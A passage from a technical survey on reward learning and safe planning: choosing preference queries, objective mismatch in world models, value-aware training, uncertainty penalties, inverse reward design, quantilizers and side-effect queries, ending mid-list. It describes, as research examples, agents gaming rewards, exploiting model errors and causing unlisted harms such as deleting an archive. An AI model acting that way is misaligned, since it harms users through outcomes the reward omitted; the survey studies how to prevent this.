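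They tested the rule with simulated users on three tasks, each of which involved learning a reward in one setting and using it in another:

- a synthetic task with 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the new setting
- a simulated robot arm that had to learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, with questions about one make of arm and tests on another
- a writing-quality task with questions about comments in a Reddit forum on pet health and tests on comments in a philosophy forum

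The measures of similarity between two rewards were how well one predicts the choices made under the other, how alike they are after adjusting for differences that can't affect the best policy (EPIC distance), and how alike their preferences are over a set of trajectories. The new rule beat information gain on all three tasks.

Ellis and colleagues put the improvement at up to 85% "in learning rewards that transfer well to new domains". The figure therefore describes how closely the learned reward matches the true one in a new setting, not how many fewer questions the learner needs or how much better the robot behaves. It is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't connect it to a particular task or measure, and an 85% gain in a distance differs greatly from an 85% gain in a log-likelihood. The writing task is also further from ordinary reward modelling than it sounds, because the "true"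 preferences were random weights on scores for readability, sentiment and relevance.

### A rare plan with a large loss

Ellis and colleagues argue that a parameter matters less if it affects only a few trajectories. Whether this is right depends on what the reward is for. Suppose the office assistant has 1,000 plans for tidying a shared drive, and the reward of a plan is

$$R = w_1 s + w_2 d$$

The feature $s$ runs from −1 for a plan that sorts everything by client to 1 for a plan that sorts everything by date. The feature $d$ is 1 for only one plan, which has $s = 0$ and also deletes an old archive. For all other plans, $d$ is 0. The user is equally likely to prefer dates ($w_1 = 1$) or clients ($w_1 = -1$). The assistant is 99.9% sure that the user would welcome the extra space ($w_2 = 5$), but there is a 0.1% chance that the archive is irreplaceable ($w_2 = -1000$). The assistant can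 ask one question, which reveals one of the weights.

| | Ask about sorting ($w_1$) | Ask about the archive ($w_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Information gain | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |
| Expected agreement on rankings afterwards | over 99.999% | 50% |
| Value of information | 0 | 1 point |

The plans form 499,500 pairs, and only 999 of these include the plan that deletes the archive. Once the assistant knows how the user likes files sorted, it can rank nearly every pair correctly. If the goal is to rank pairs accurately on average, the assistant is right to ignore $w_2$.

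But the assistant will carry out the plan with the highest average score. Few of the candidate plans delete the archive. Deleting it is worth 3.995 points on average, though, and no other plan is worth more than 1, so the assistant will delete it however the user likes files sorted. Asking about the archive would avoid a loss of 1,000 points one time in a thousand.

The rules that focus on decisions handle this case differently. With maximum regret, measured as a difference in points, the assistant asks the right question by showing the user the deletion plan next to an ordinary one. Under Lindner's rule, the assistant might draw 100 reward functions to find its candidate policies. There is a 90% chance that deleting the archive is harmless under all of them, and then every candidate deletes it, leaving no difference to ask about. An assistant using 95% value at risk would stop asking, because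 that value is zero.

Under the rule of Ellis and colleagues, the assistant's question depends on $f$. If $f$ measures agreement on rankings, the assistant asks about sorting. If $f$ is the negative of the number of points lost by acting on one reward when the other is true, it asks about the archive. The designer therefore has to decide which errors matter before the learner asks anything.

### Selection for language models

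Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble could choose useful comparisons of summaries to label. Each member was a copy of the same 417-million-parameter language model with a new final layer, trained on a different random half of the training data. The learner repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and selected the one that looked most informative for labeling, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried three selection rules, including choosing the comparison with the highest variance between members, and none did significantly better than random choice.

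To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained another model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues later found that such models do share errors. Random selection may also work unusually well for summaries. In earlier work, a similar ensemble method had helped in about three quarters of the robot-control and Atari tasks.

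Starting from a model already trained to judge responses, as *RewardUQ* recommends, might have given better estimates of uncertainty, but better estimates don't always lead to better behavior. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) developed a faster way to track uncertainty in a neural reward model. In robot-control tasks, it predicted preferences at least as well as ensembles and other standard methods given the same number of questions, but the resulting policies were only about as good as those from the other methods. Tests of this kind can hide differences between rewards. Shin and colleagues had to discard many standard tasks because replacing every reward with zero or a constant worked about as well as using the true rewards. Disagreement did best in their experiments on the remaining tasks.

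Choosing which examples to label has worked for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a model trained with half the labelling budget matched one trained on all the data, and beat random selection with the same budget by 3.3%. Choosing examples by both the disagreement between ensemble heads and the uncertainty of the prediction itself worked better than using either alone.

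Results for general preference data depend on what the labels are for. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected responses from 30 language models, used several rules to select pairs for an AI judge to label, and trained both a language model and a reward model on each resulting dataset. The language models learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses without a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement in benchmark scores over the starting model:

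| How the pairs were chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One strong and one weak model, no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing at random for the language model, and no better for the reward model after accounting for random variation. Looking for pairs with a large gap in quality worked well for both. A language model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

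A pair with a large gap between its responses can be useful to DPO even though the learner can often predict the label, because DPO uses the pair mainly as an example of what to do and what to avoid. The best result for the language model came from pairs that nobody labelled. These gains are therefore weak evidence on whether asking people questions resolves the uncertainty that matters.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite: asking about near-ties, because they are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the most informative. This makes sense when the aim is to learn the reward accurately, but choosing the wrong response does little harm when the two really are almost equally good.

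Large gaps between responses don't always help either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of their own latest responses. The selection rule chose the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. It had no consistent advantage over random selection and made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. One possible reason this result differs from that of *ActiveUltraFeedback* is that responses from a single model differ less in quality than responses from 30 models.

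The rule did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, when it was trained for harmlessness. With random selection, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point. Oh and colleagues found no matching improvement in how often judges preferred the trained model's responses, so comparing win rates alone would have missed the benefit.

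## Prediction accuracy and planning quality in world models

An agent that acts over many steps needs to predict what its actions will do as well as how much people will like the results. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a world model, which predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. The agent uses these predictions to compare plans before acting. Developers usually train the world model to predict everything in its data, although a good plan may depend on only a few things. Uncertainty about the rest can make a cautious planner avoid safe actions.

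### Accurate models that plan badly

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. The usual method solves two separate problems:

$$\text{Training: } \max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad \text{Control: } \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that a world model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $r$ is the reward. The reward appears only in the control problem, so training gives no extra weight to the predictions the planner relies on.

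Lambert and colleagues collected 1,000 world models for cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 for half cheetah, a simulated running robot. They compared each model's accuracy with the average reward a planner earned using it. When they measured accuracy on data from expert runs, the planner tended to earn more reward with more accurate models, though with a lot of scatter. When the test data covered the whole range of possible states, they found no clear trend.

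They also took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its final layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the planner's reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on held-out data rose slightly. A standard accuracy test can therefore miss an error that nearly halves the reward. The experiment doesn't show how common such errors are, since models aren't ordinarily trained to have them.

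A planner can also find such errors by itself. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky et al., 2021) points out that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong, much as best-of-n sampling finds responses that a reward model overrates. But a model with large errors can still support good plans if the agent never visits the states where those errors occur.

There is a mathematical case for accuracy, but it is weak for imperfect models. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the standard result:

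$$\big|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\big| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\sqrt{\epsilon_M} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\big)$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $J$ is the total reward it earns on average, either in the real environment $M$ or in the learned model $\hat M$. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. The KL divergence $\epsilon_M$ measures the model's error on the training data, and the KL divergence $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data.

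With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, total reward lies between −100 and 100. Even for the policy that collected the data, the bound guarantees an estimate within one point of the true value only when the model's error is below about five billionths of a nat, which few real models come close to achieving.

### Approaches to the mismatch

Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data close to the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Models trained only on points very near that trajectory did worse, because the planner's actions sometimes took the cart away from it, where the model had no training data. A model therefore also needs to predict accurately in the situations that follow a mistake.

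Wei and colleagues sort the solutions in 46 papers into four groups:

- Distribution correction adjusts training for the difference between the data the agent has and the situations its current policy leads to.
- Control-as-inference treats learning the model and learning the policy as a single problem in probability.
- Value equivalence looks for models that give the same values as the real environment.
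- Differentiable planning makes the planner part of the training process, so that the results of planning directly adjust the model.

Some of these methods deliberately train an inaccurate model. Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy on the same objective. The best model under that objective multiplies each trajectory's probability by its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If rewards of 10 and 1 are equally likely in reality, the model gives the 10 a probability of 91%. This optimism can speed up exploration. To compensate, the method lowers the policy's reward for transitions that are less likely in reality than in the model. The model's predictions are still far too optimistic to use as forecasts.

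### Being right about value

The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total discounted reward that a policy can expect to earn from there. Planners often use a world model only to calculate such values. In 2017, Farahmand and colleagues therefore proposed a value-aware loss, which Wei and colleagues describe as the first of its kind. In terms of averages, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat M) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\max_{V \in \mathcal{F}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat M}[V(s')]\,\big|^2\Big]$$

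The model's designer doesn't know the true value function, so the loss uses whichever function in a set $\mathcal{F}$ gives the model the largest error. Suppose blowing leaves do not affect a robot's deliveries, and every function in $\mathcal{F}$ gives the same value to two states that differ only in where the leaves are. Then errors in predicting the leaves do not increase the loss, however large they are. A later version replaces the worst case with the agent's latest estimate of the value function, which makes the loss easier to calculate.

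Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. A planner can calculate the value of a policy by repeating the Bellman update, which adds the next reward to the discounted value of the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\, s' \sim M}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the same update calculated with a learned model. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

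$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from the model as from the real environment. The corresponding training loss sums the differences between the model's results and the environment's over all those policies and functions.

Many different models can satisfy the definition. With 100 states, four actions and known rewards, an exact model has 39,600 independent transition probabilities. If the planner considers all four actions but needs only ten value functions, Grimm and colleagues' bound allows the model to vary in up to 36,000 dimensions without affecting any update. Adding policies or functions reduces the number of dimensions that can vary, and only the exact model is equivalent for all policies and all functions.

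Grimm and colleagues restricted the size of the models and trained them for either value equivalence or accuracy. On two small grid tasks and cartpole, the value-equivalent models generally produced better policies, especially when the restrictions were tight. Grimm and colleagues also interpret MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, as an application of value equivalence. Its model predicts rewards, values and promising moves instead of future board positions.

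The advantage of value-aware training is smaller when a model has enough capacity to represent everything. Wei and colleagues describe one value-aware method that learned much the same models as ordinary training when the networks were large. It did better only when the networks had fewer layers or the state contained many irrelevant details. Another value-aware method was no better than ordinary training on simulated robots, even with such details in the state.

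### Two penalties on uncertainty

The same distinction applies to a planner's uncertainty. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, so it cannot correct a mistake in its model by trying something out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact formula for how much a learned model overestimates a policy:

$$J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi) = \gamma\,\bar{\mathbb{E}}_{(s,a)}\big[G(s,a)\big], \qquad G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat M}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M}[V(s')]$$

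where $\bar{\mathbb{E}}$ adds up the discounted expectations over the steps the policy takes in the learned model, and $V$ is the policy's value in the real environment.

This can be shown with a rollout that follows the learned model for some number of steps and the real environment after that. Switching one step later changes the total reward by the discounted value of $G$ at that step. Adding up these changes, from switching at the start to never switching, gives the whole difference in total reward between the real environment and the model.

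This formula contains only decision-relevant errors, since a wrong prediction that leaves the value unchanged contributes nothing. But $V$ is unknown, so Yu and colleagues replace $G$ with an upper bound that depends on how much the predicted and real next states differ in any respect. The planner then maximizes a penalised reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

If $u$ is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, and $\lambda$ is large enough, the total penalised reward never exceeds the real total. In practice, the method estimates $u$ from the model's predicted variance, which is not guaranteed to be as large as the error. Part of that variance comes from randomness in the environment rather than error in the model.

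Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such penalties are loose bounds on the error that matters. Their method, MOBILE, calculates the value of an action with each model in an ensemble and penalises the spread of the results:

$$u_{\text{value}}(s,a) = \mathrm{std}_i\Big(r_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat M_i}[V(s')]\Big)$$

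Take the delivery robot's choice between the road, worth 6 points, and the frozen pond, worth 10 if the ice holds and −100 if it breaks. In an ensemble of 50 world models, 49 predict that the ice will hold and one predicts that the robot will end up a metre lower, in the water. Leaves are blowing across the road, and the models' predictions of where they will land have a standard deviation of 3 metres. With a weight of 1 on each penalty and no discounting, the scores are:

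| | Road | Pond |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 6 | 7.8 |
| Disagreement about the next state | 3 metres | 0.14 metres |
| Disagreement about value | 0 | 15.4 points |
| Score with next-state penalty | 3 | 7.7 |
| Score with value penalty | 6 | −7.6 |

Without a penalty, the robot crosses the pond. The next-state penalty makes this worse because it subtracts 3 points from the road's score and almost nothing from the pond's, and a higher weight would widen the gap. The value penalty does not change the road's score, and at any weight above about 0.12, it makes the robot take the road.

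A designer could fix the next-state penalty by scaling down the leaf measurements, but that means deciding by hand what matters. Neither penalty would help if all 50 models predicted solid ice.

### What the penalties correct

MOBILE does better than MOPO on standard benchmarks. On 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots where 100 is roughly expert performance, MOPO averages 70.3 and MOBILE 80.0. The gap is larger on NeoRL, which has more limited data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VIPO*, report averages there of 28.5 for MOPO and 60.7 for MOBILE. They also found that MOPO's penalty did not rise as they removed training data, although less data should mean more uncertainty. Their own method uses value to train the model itself, by reducing the inconsistency between the values the model implies and those learned directly from the data.

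These scores fit the argument for measuring uncertainty about value, but they don't establish it, because the penalties may work for a different reason. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true dynamics of the simulator. The model then had no errors, so both kinds of penalty fell to zero. If model errors had been the whole problem, performance should have stayed the same or improved. The scores for three tasks with medium-quality data were:

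| | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | Value pessimism, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to short simulations. To stop prediction errors from building up, these methods simulate only a few steps from a recorded state, then use an estimated value for everything that would follow. Some states can appear only at the last step, so training uses their estimated values but never corrects them. The agent then learns to head for whichever of these states it overrates most. In a small test environment, correcting the values of just 0.4% of the states solved the problem.

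The last column of the table shows their remedy, which is to train several value functions and use the lowest estimate. The older penalties had already partly corrected for overestimated values by accident, because uncertainty about the next state also tends to rise far from the data, where the states with overestimated values are.

This also reveals a gap in MOBILE's penalty, which is zero whenever every world model predicts the same next state, however wrong the estimated value of that state may be. A planner therefore has to account for uncertainty in its value estimates as well as in its predictions. Sims and colleagues note that world models for these benchmarks are very accurate, so prediction errors may matter more elsewhere.

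### Planning without a penalty

A penalty can also stop an agent from learning something useful. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. The models in an ensemble trained on these data disagree roughly ten times as much about the second machine, so if the penalty on disagreement is large enough, the agent never tries it.

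An agent that maximizes its average reward over the ensemble tries the second machine a few times, then settles on the better one. Resolving the uncertainty is worthwhile because a bad try loses very little reward, while finding a better machine improves the many choices the agent has left. The robot risks a larger loss if it tests the pond.

Ni and colleagues extended this approach to simulated robots. They removed the penalty and simulated much longer plans, often 64 to 512 steps, which reduces the influence of the estimated value at the end. With a discount of 0.99, that value has a weight of 95% after five steps but only 8% after 256. The method still uses uncertainty by ending a simulation when the models' predictions for the next step differ too much.

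Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven. It did best on low-quality data, where staying close to recorded behavior means copying poor decisions. But benchmark scores are average rewards, so they don't show how often such an agent would take a rare, disastrous risk.

### Harms outside the reward

The main objection to value-aware models is that they may discard information that someone later needs. The 2021 follow-up *Proper Value Equivalence* presents the ability to "disregard aspects of the environment which are not related to the task" as a strength of such models. Suppose a cat is asleep under the leaves, and the robot's reward covers only the delivery. Running over the cat does not change the value of any state, so a value-equivalent model can leave the cat out. The value penalty is zero for the cat, as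 it was for the leaves. The next-state penalty might have kept the robot off that road, but only by accident.

If the owner later adds a penalty for hurting animals, a general predictive model could help the robot plan around the cat, provided it represents cats. A model fitted to the old reward would probably have to learn about cats first.

One reply is to train the model on many rewards. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that gives correct updates for several functions also does so for every weighted sum of them. A designer could therefore include functions for known harms, such as the chance of hitting an animal, before deciding how much each should count. This doesn't cover an unlisted harm unless its function is a weighted sum of those on the list.

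The evidence on transfer is encouraging but incomplete. Wei and colleagues describe an agent that trained on 80 tasks and, after further training on new ones, did almost twice as well as an agent that started from scratch. That work did not measure whether the agent's world model had become more accurate. In another study they cite, training on many tasks helped the agent transfer to new ones without making its world model more accurate.

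Designers can also train a model to predict both values and observations. This keeps more information, but they have to choose how much accuracy about value to give up for accuracy about everything else. Training a model to predict observations does not guarantee that it includes the cat either, because a small animal that rarely appears in the recordings has little effect on average accuracy.

A general predictive model can also fail to adapt when its environment changes. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained Dreamer, an agent with a learned world model, in a maze where lava was harmful, then made the lava safe. Dreamer never found the shortcut across it. When safe lava became harmful instead, Dreamer adapted fully. One likely reason is that an agent that avoids a hazard gets no evidence that it has become safe.

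Value-aware models are also harder to inspect. An engineer who finds a false prediction in an ordinary world model can correct it, but in a value-equivalent model the error may be harmless, and correcting it in some states but not others could make the plans worse. Wei and colleagues expect that faults in the reward itself will be harder to find and fix in such systems. A separate predictive model, trained without the reward, would give engineers something to compare the plans against. Keeping both models takes more resources, but it lets the planner ignore details that don't affect the reward while a separate check looks for important things the reward omits.

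## Cautious planning when the reward is uncertain

A planner with a perfect world model can still cause harm if its reward omits something people care about, such as the safety of a sleeping cat. One response is to make the planner uncertain about the reward. It then considers many rewards its designer might have meant and prefers actions that are acceptable under all of them. This can protect against harms that nobody listed, but it can also keep the planner from doing anything new.

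### What a written reward leaves open

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, not as its definition. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target across dirt paths and lawns. Her reward is higher for dirt than for grass and doesn't account for lava, because she didn't expect any.

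The reward of a route is $w^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ counts its features, such as the number of grass cells, and $w$ gives each feature a weight. Inverse reward design assumes that Alice probably wrote weights $\tilde w$ that produce good behavior in the environment she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $w^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count when the robot follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment, and $\alpha$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, the robot's belief about the true reward after seeing hers:

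$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\alpha\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\sum_v \exp(\alpha\, w^\top\tilde\phi_v)}\,P(w)$$

The sum covers every reward $v$ that Alice could have written. It stops the robot from judging a candidate true reward more likely merely because whatever Alice wrote would score well under it. Calculating the sum exactly requires solving a planning problem for each $v$, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

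The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The lava weight multiplies zero in every exponent and drops out of the fraction. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about the lava weight as it was before, even if Alice's reward included a number for it.

The same thing happens with features that always occur together. If two sensors agree on every cell in training, the formula depends only on the sum of their weights, and the robot can't tell which sensor Alice cares about. The robot also can't learn the weight of a feature that every route contains in the same amount, but that matters less, because the feature cancels when routes are compared, just as a prompt offset cancels when responses are compared.

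### Planning for the worst reward

A wide posterior has no effect on a planner that maximizes average reward. The average of $w^\top\phi$ is the average weight times $\phi$, so the planner acts as if it were certain of the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ from the posterior and choose the route $\xi$ with the best worst case, in one of two ways:

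$$\max_\xi \min_i w_i^\top\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi \sum_{s\in\xi}\min_i w_i^\top\phi(s)$$

The first version uses one worst-case reward for the whole route, while the second can use a different one for each cell $s$. The second is more cautious and worked better in their tests. They suggest this is because a sample seldom contains a single reward that is bad for every kind of terrain.

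A closely related rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average reward. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply such rules to choosing a language model's response when people want different things. They show that, for small deviations, this penalised score equals the lowest average reward over all distributions within a certain distance of the sampled one.

Worst-case scores, like those of an ensemble's members, need a common zero, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Giving the starting position a score of zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure, which is sensible on a lawn but not on a railway crossing. Giving the average features seen in training a score of zero worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The designer's choice of zero therefore helps determine what the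 robot treats as safe.

### Lava and gold

The experiments used small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered a lava cell. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through lava, while one that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning mostly avoided it. The method also helped when lava looked like the target to one of two sensors, because the robot preferred a target that both sensors recognized.

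In a harder version, the robot had only 50 numbers describing each cell and no lava detector. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. When the reward used the output of a terrain classifier instead, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The only new terrain in these tests was lava, and the score counted only how often the robot entered it, so a robot that refused to enter any unfamiliar cell would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

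To see why, suppose going around a patch of unfamiliar terrain is worth 6 points and crossing it is worth 10 plus the terrain's unknown reward. The robot thinks that reward is equally likely to be −20, −10, 0, 10 or 20. Crossing is worth 10 points on average but −10 in the worst case, so a cautious robot goes around whatever the patch really is:

| What the patch turns out to be | Crossing | Going around |
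|---|---|---|
| Lava (−20) | −10 | 6 |
| Gravel (0) | 10 | 6 |
| Gold (20) | 30 | 6 |

The uncertainty is decision-relevant because knowing the terrain's reward before choosing would be worth 4.4 points. But the robot has the same belief in all three rows, so no method of planning with that belief can distinguish lava from gold.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar example, in which a robot learns from demonstrations that never cross one tile. Based on average rewards, cutting through the tile is worth 8.0 points and going around it is worth 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of cutting through to 2.7, so the robot goes around.

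Telling the robot that most new features are harmless is of limited help. If it believes that only one new feature in twenty is harmful, more than 99% of samples of 100 rewards will still include at least one in which a given new feature is harmful. The worst-case rule then avoids that feature as if harm were certain. A penalty on standard deviation accounts for the odds, but it also discourages the robot from approaching a feature that might be gold.

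### Staying close to ordinary actions

Another way to limit unlisted harms is to restrict how far a system may depart from what people normally do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposed the quantilizer to do this in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$ over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10% of $D$.

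No action can become more than ten times as likely as before. For a quantilizer $Q$ that uses the top fraction $q$, and any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), quantilizing is also optimal among strategies with this limit. A strategy that respects the limit for every possible cost must respect it when the cost falls on a single action. It therefore can't give any action a probability above $D(a)/q$, and the best strategy gives that much probability to the highest-ranked actions until the probabilities add up to one.

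If the assistant with 1,000 plans for tidying a shared drive knows that the user likes files sorted by date, the one plan that deletes an archive has the highest expected score, so a maximizer always carries it out. A 0.1-quantilizer that starts from an even distribution picks one of the best 100 plans at random, so it deletes the archive 1% of the time. If the archive is irreplaceable, the quantilizer loses 10 points on average, while the maximizer loses 1,000. Choosing at random from all 1,000 plans would lose 1 point on average, so the quantilizer's loss is exactly at its limit of 10 times that amount.

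Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound. The system can select only a response it has drawn, so n draws make any response at most n times as likely to be selected as it would be with a single draw. Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 responses for each prompt, and the bound gives little protection when n is that large.

A quantilizer's protection comes from its base distribution, not from an estimate of uncertainty, and fails if harmful actions are common in that distribution. The protection also weakens over repeated decisions. If an agent uses a 0.1-quantilizer separately for each of five decisions, some sequences of actions can become 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that nobody has explained where a trusted distribution would come from, and that lowering $q$ may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails.

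Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the reward the agent sees and a part it doesn't. If the unseen part has an upper limit, so that the visible reward can leave out harms but not unlimited benefits, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Without that limit, demonstrations that are fine on average might include some actions with huge unseen benefits and others with huge unseen losses. A quantilizer could keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones, so only plain imitation has a guarantee.

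Carey tested quantilizers on human demonstrations of three games. In one, a hopping robot earned visible reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained on that reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat agents trained on the visible reward in all three games, but only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping game did substantially better than imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a pinball game, the only one of the three where the guarantee applied. Carey points out that the learned versions only approximate the ideal quantilizer in the theorem.

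### Avoiding what has never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a stronger guarantee for an idealized agent. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible world models, which predict both observations and rewards. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until those left out have a total probability of at most $\delta$, a small number. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case among the selected models. It can also let a mentor, such as a person, choose the action.

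Let $E$ be any event that has never happened. To prove that the agent probably won't cause it, Cohen and Hutter compare the true world $\mu$ with an imaginary world $\mu_E$, which gives no reward ever again once $E$ happens. The two worlds are identical until then, so no observation before $E$ can change their relative probability. If the agent keeps $\mu_E$ in its set, then in the worst case causing $E$ is worth nothing. The agent will choose something else or, if nothing else has a positive worst-case value, let the mentor decide.

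The remaining risk is that $\mu_E$ becomes too improbable to stay in the set. The true world's probability can fall by chance, but the chance that it ever drops to one part in $k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$, and the probability of $\mu_E$ moves with it. This gives

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first}) \ge 1-\frac{\delta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability the agent gave $\mu_E$ at the start. If that was one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\delta$ to be one in a hundred million. The agent then has to plan for extremely improbable worlds.

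The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that working out whether $E$ has happened takes no more computation than those models allow, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. To rule out a catastrophe, people must also trust the mentor not to cause it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they give no limit on how long this takes. Computers could run the agent only with very simple models.

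$E$ can be a good event or a bad one. The agent avoids curing a disease for the first time for the same reason that it avoids starting an epidemic. Once $E$ has happened, whether by accident or because the mentor chose it, the theorem does not guarantee against a repeat.

### Asking only about what affects the plan

A planner can treat an unknown feature as dangerous until someone explains it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets a robot ask its designer to compare possible rewards. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combines these questions with worst-case planning. The robot collects the environments it encounters during deployment, asks about them in batches, and plans cautiously in the meantime. In grid-world tests, the robot quickly learned how to treat features that first appeared in later batches.

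Liampas chooses the questions that reveal most about the reward as a whole, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) focuses questions on features that the training signal left unspecified. An unspecified feature may still have no effect on the best plan. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) first identify which features could affect the plan.

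In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The robot knows that it may change some features of the world, such as its own position, and must not change others. It doesn't know whether the user minds a dirty carpet, a moved box or an open door. Until it has permission, it treats all of these as features it must not change.

The algorithm works out which of them could matter:

1. Find the best plan if the robot may change every unknown feature. The plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
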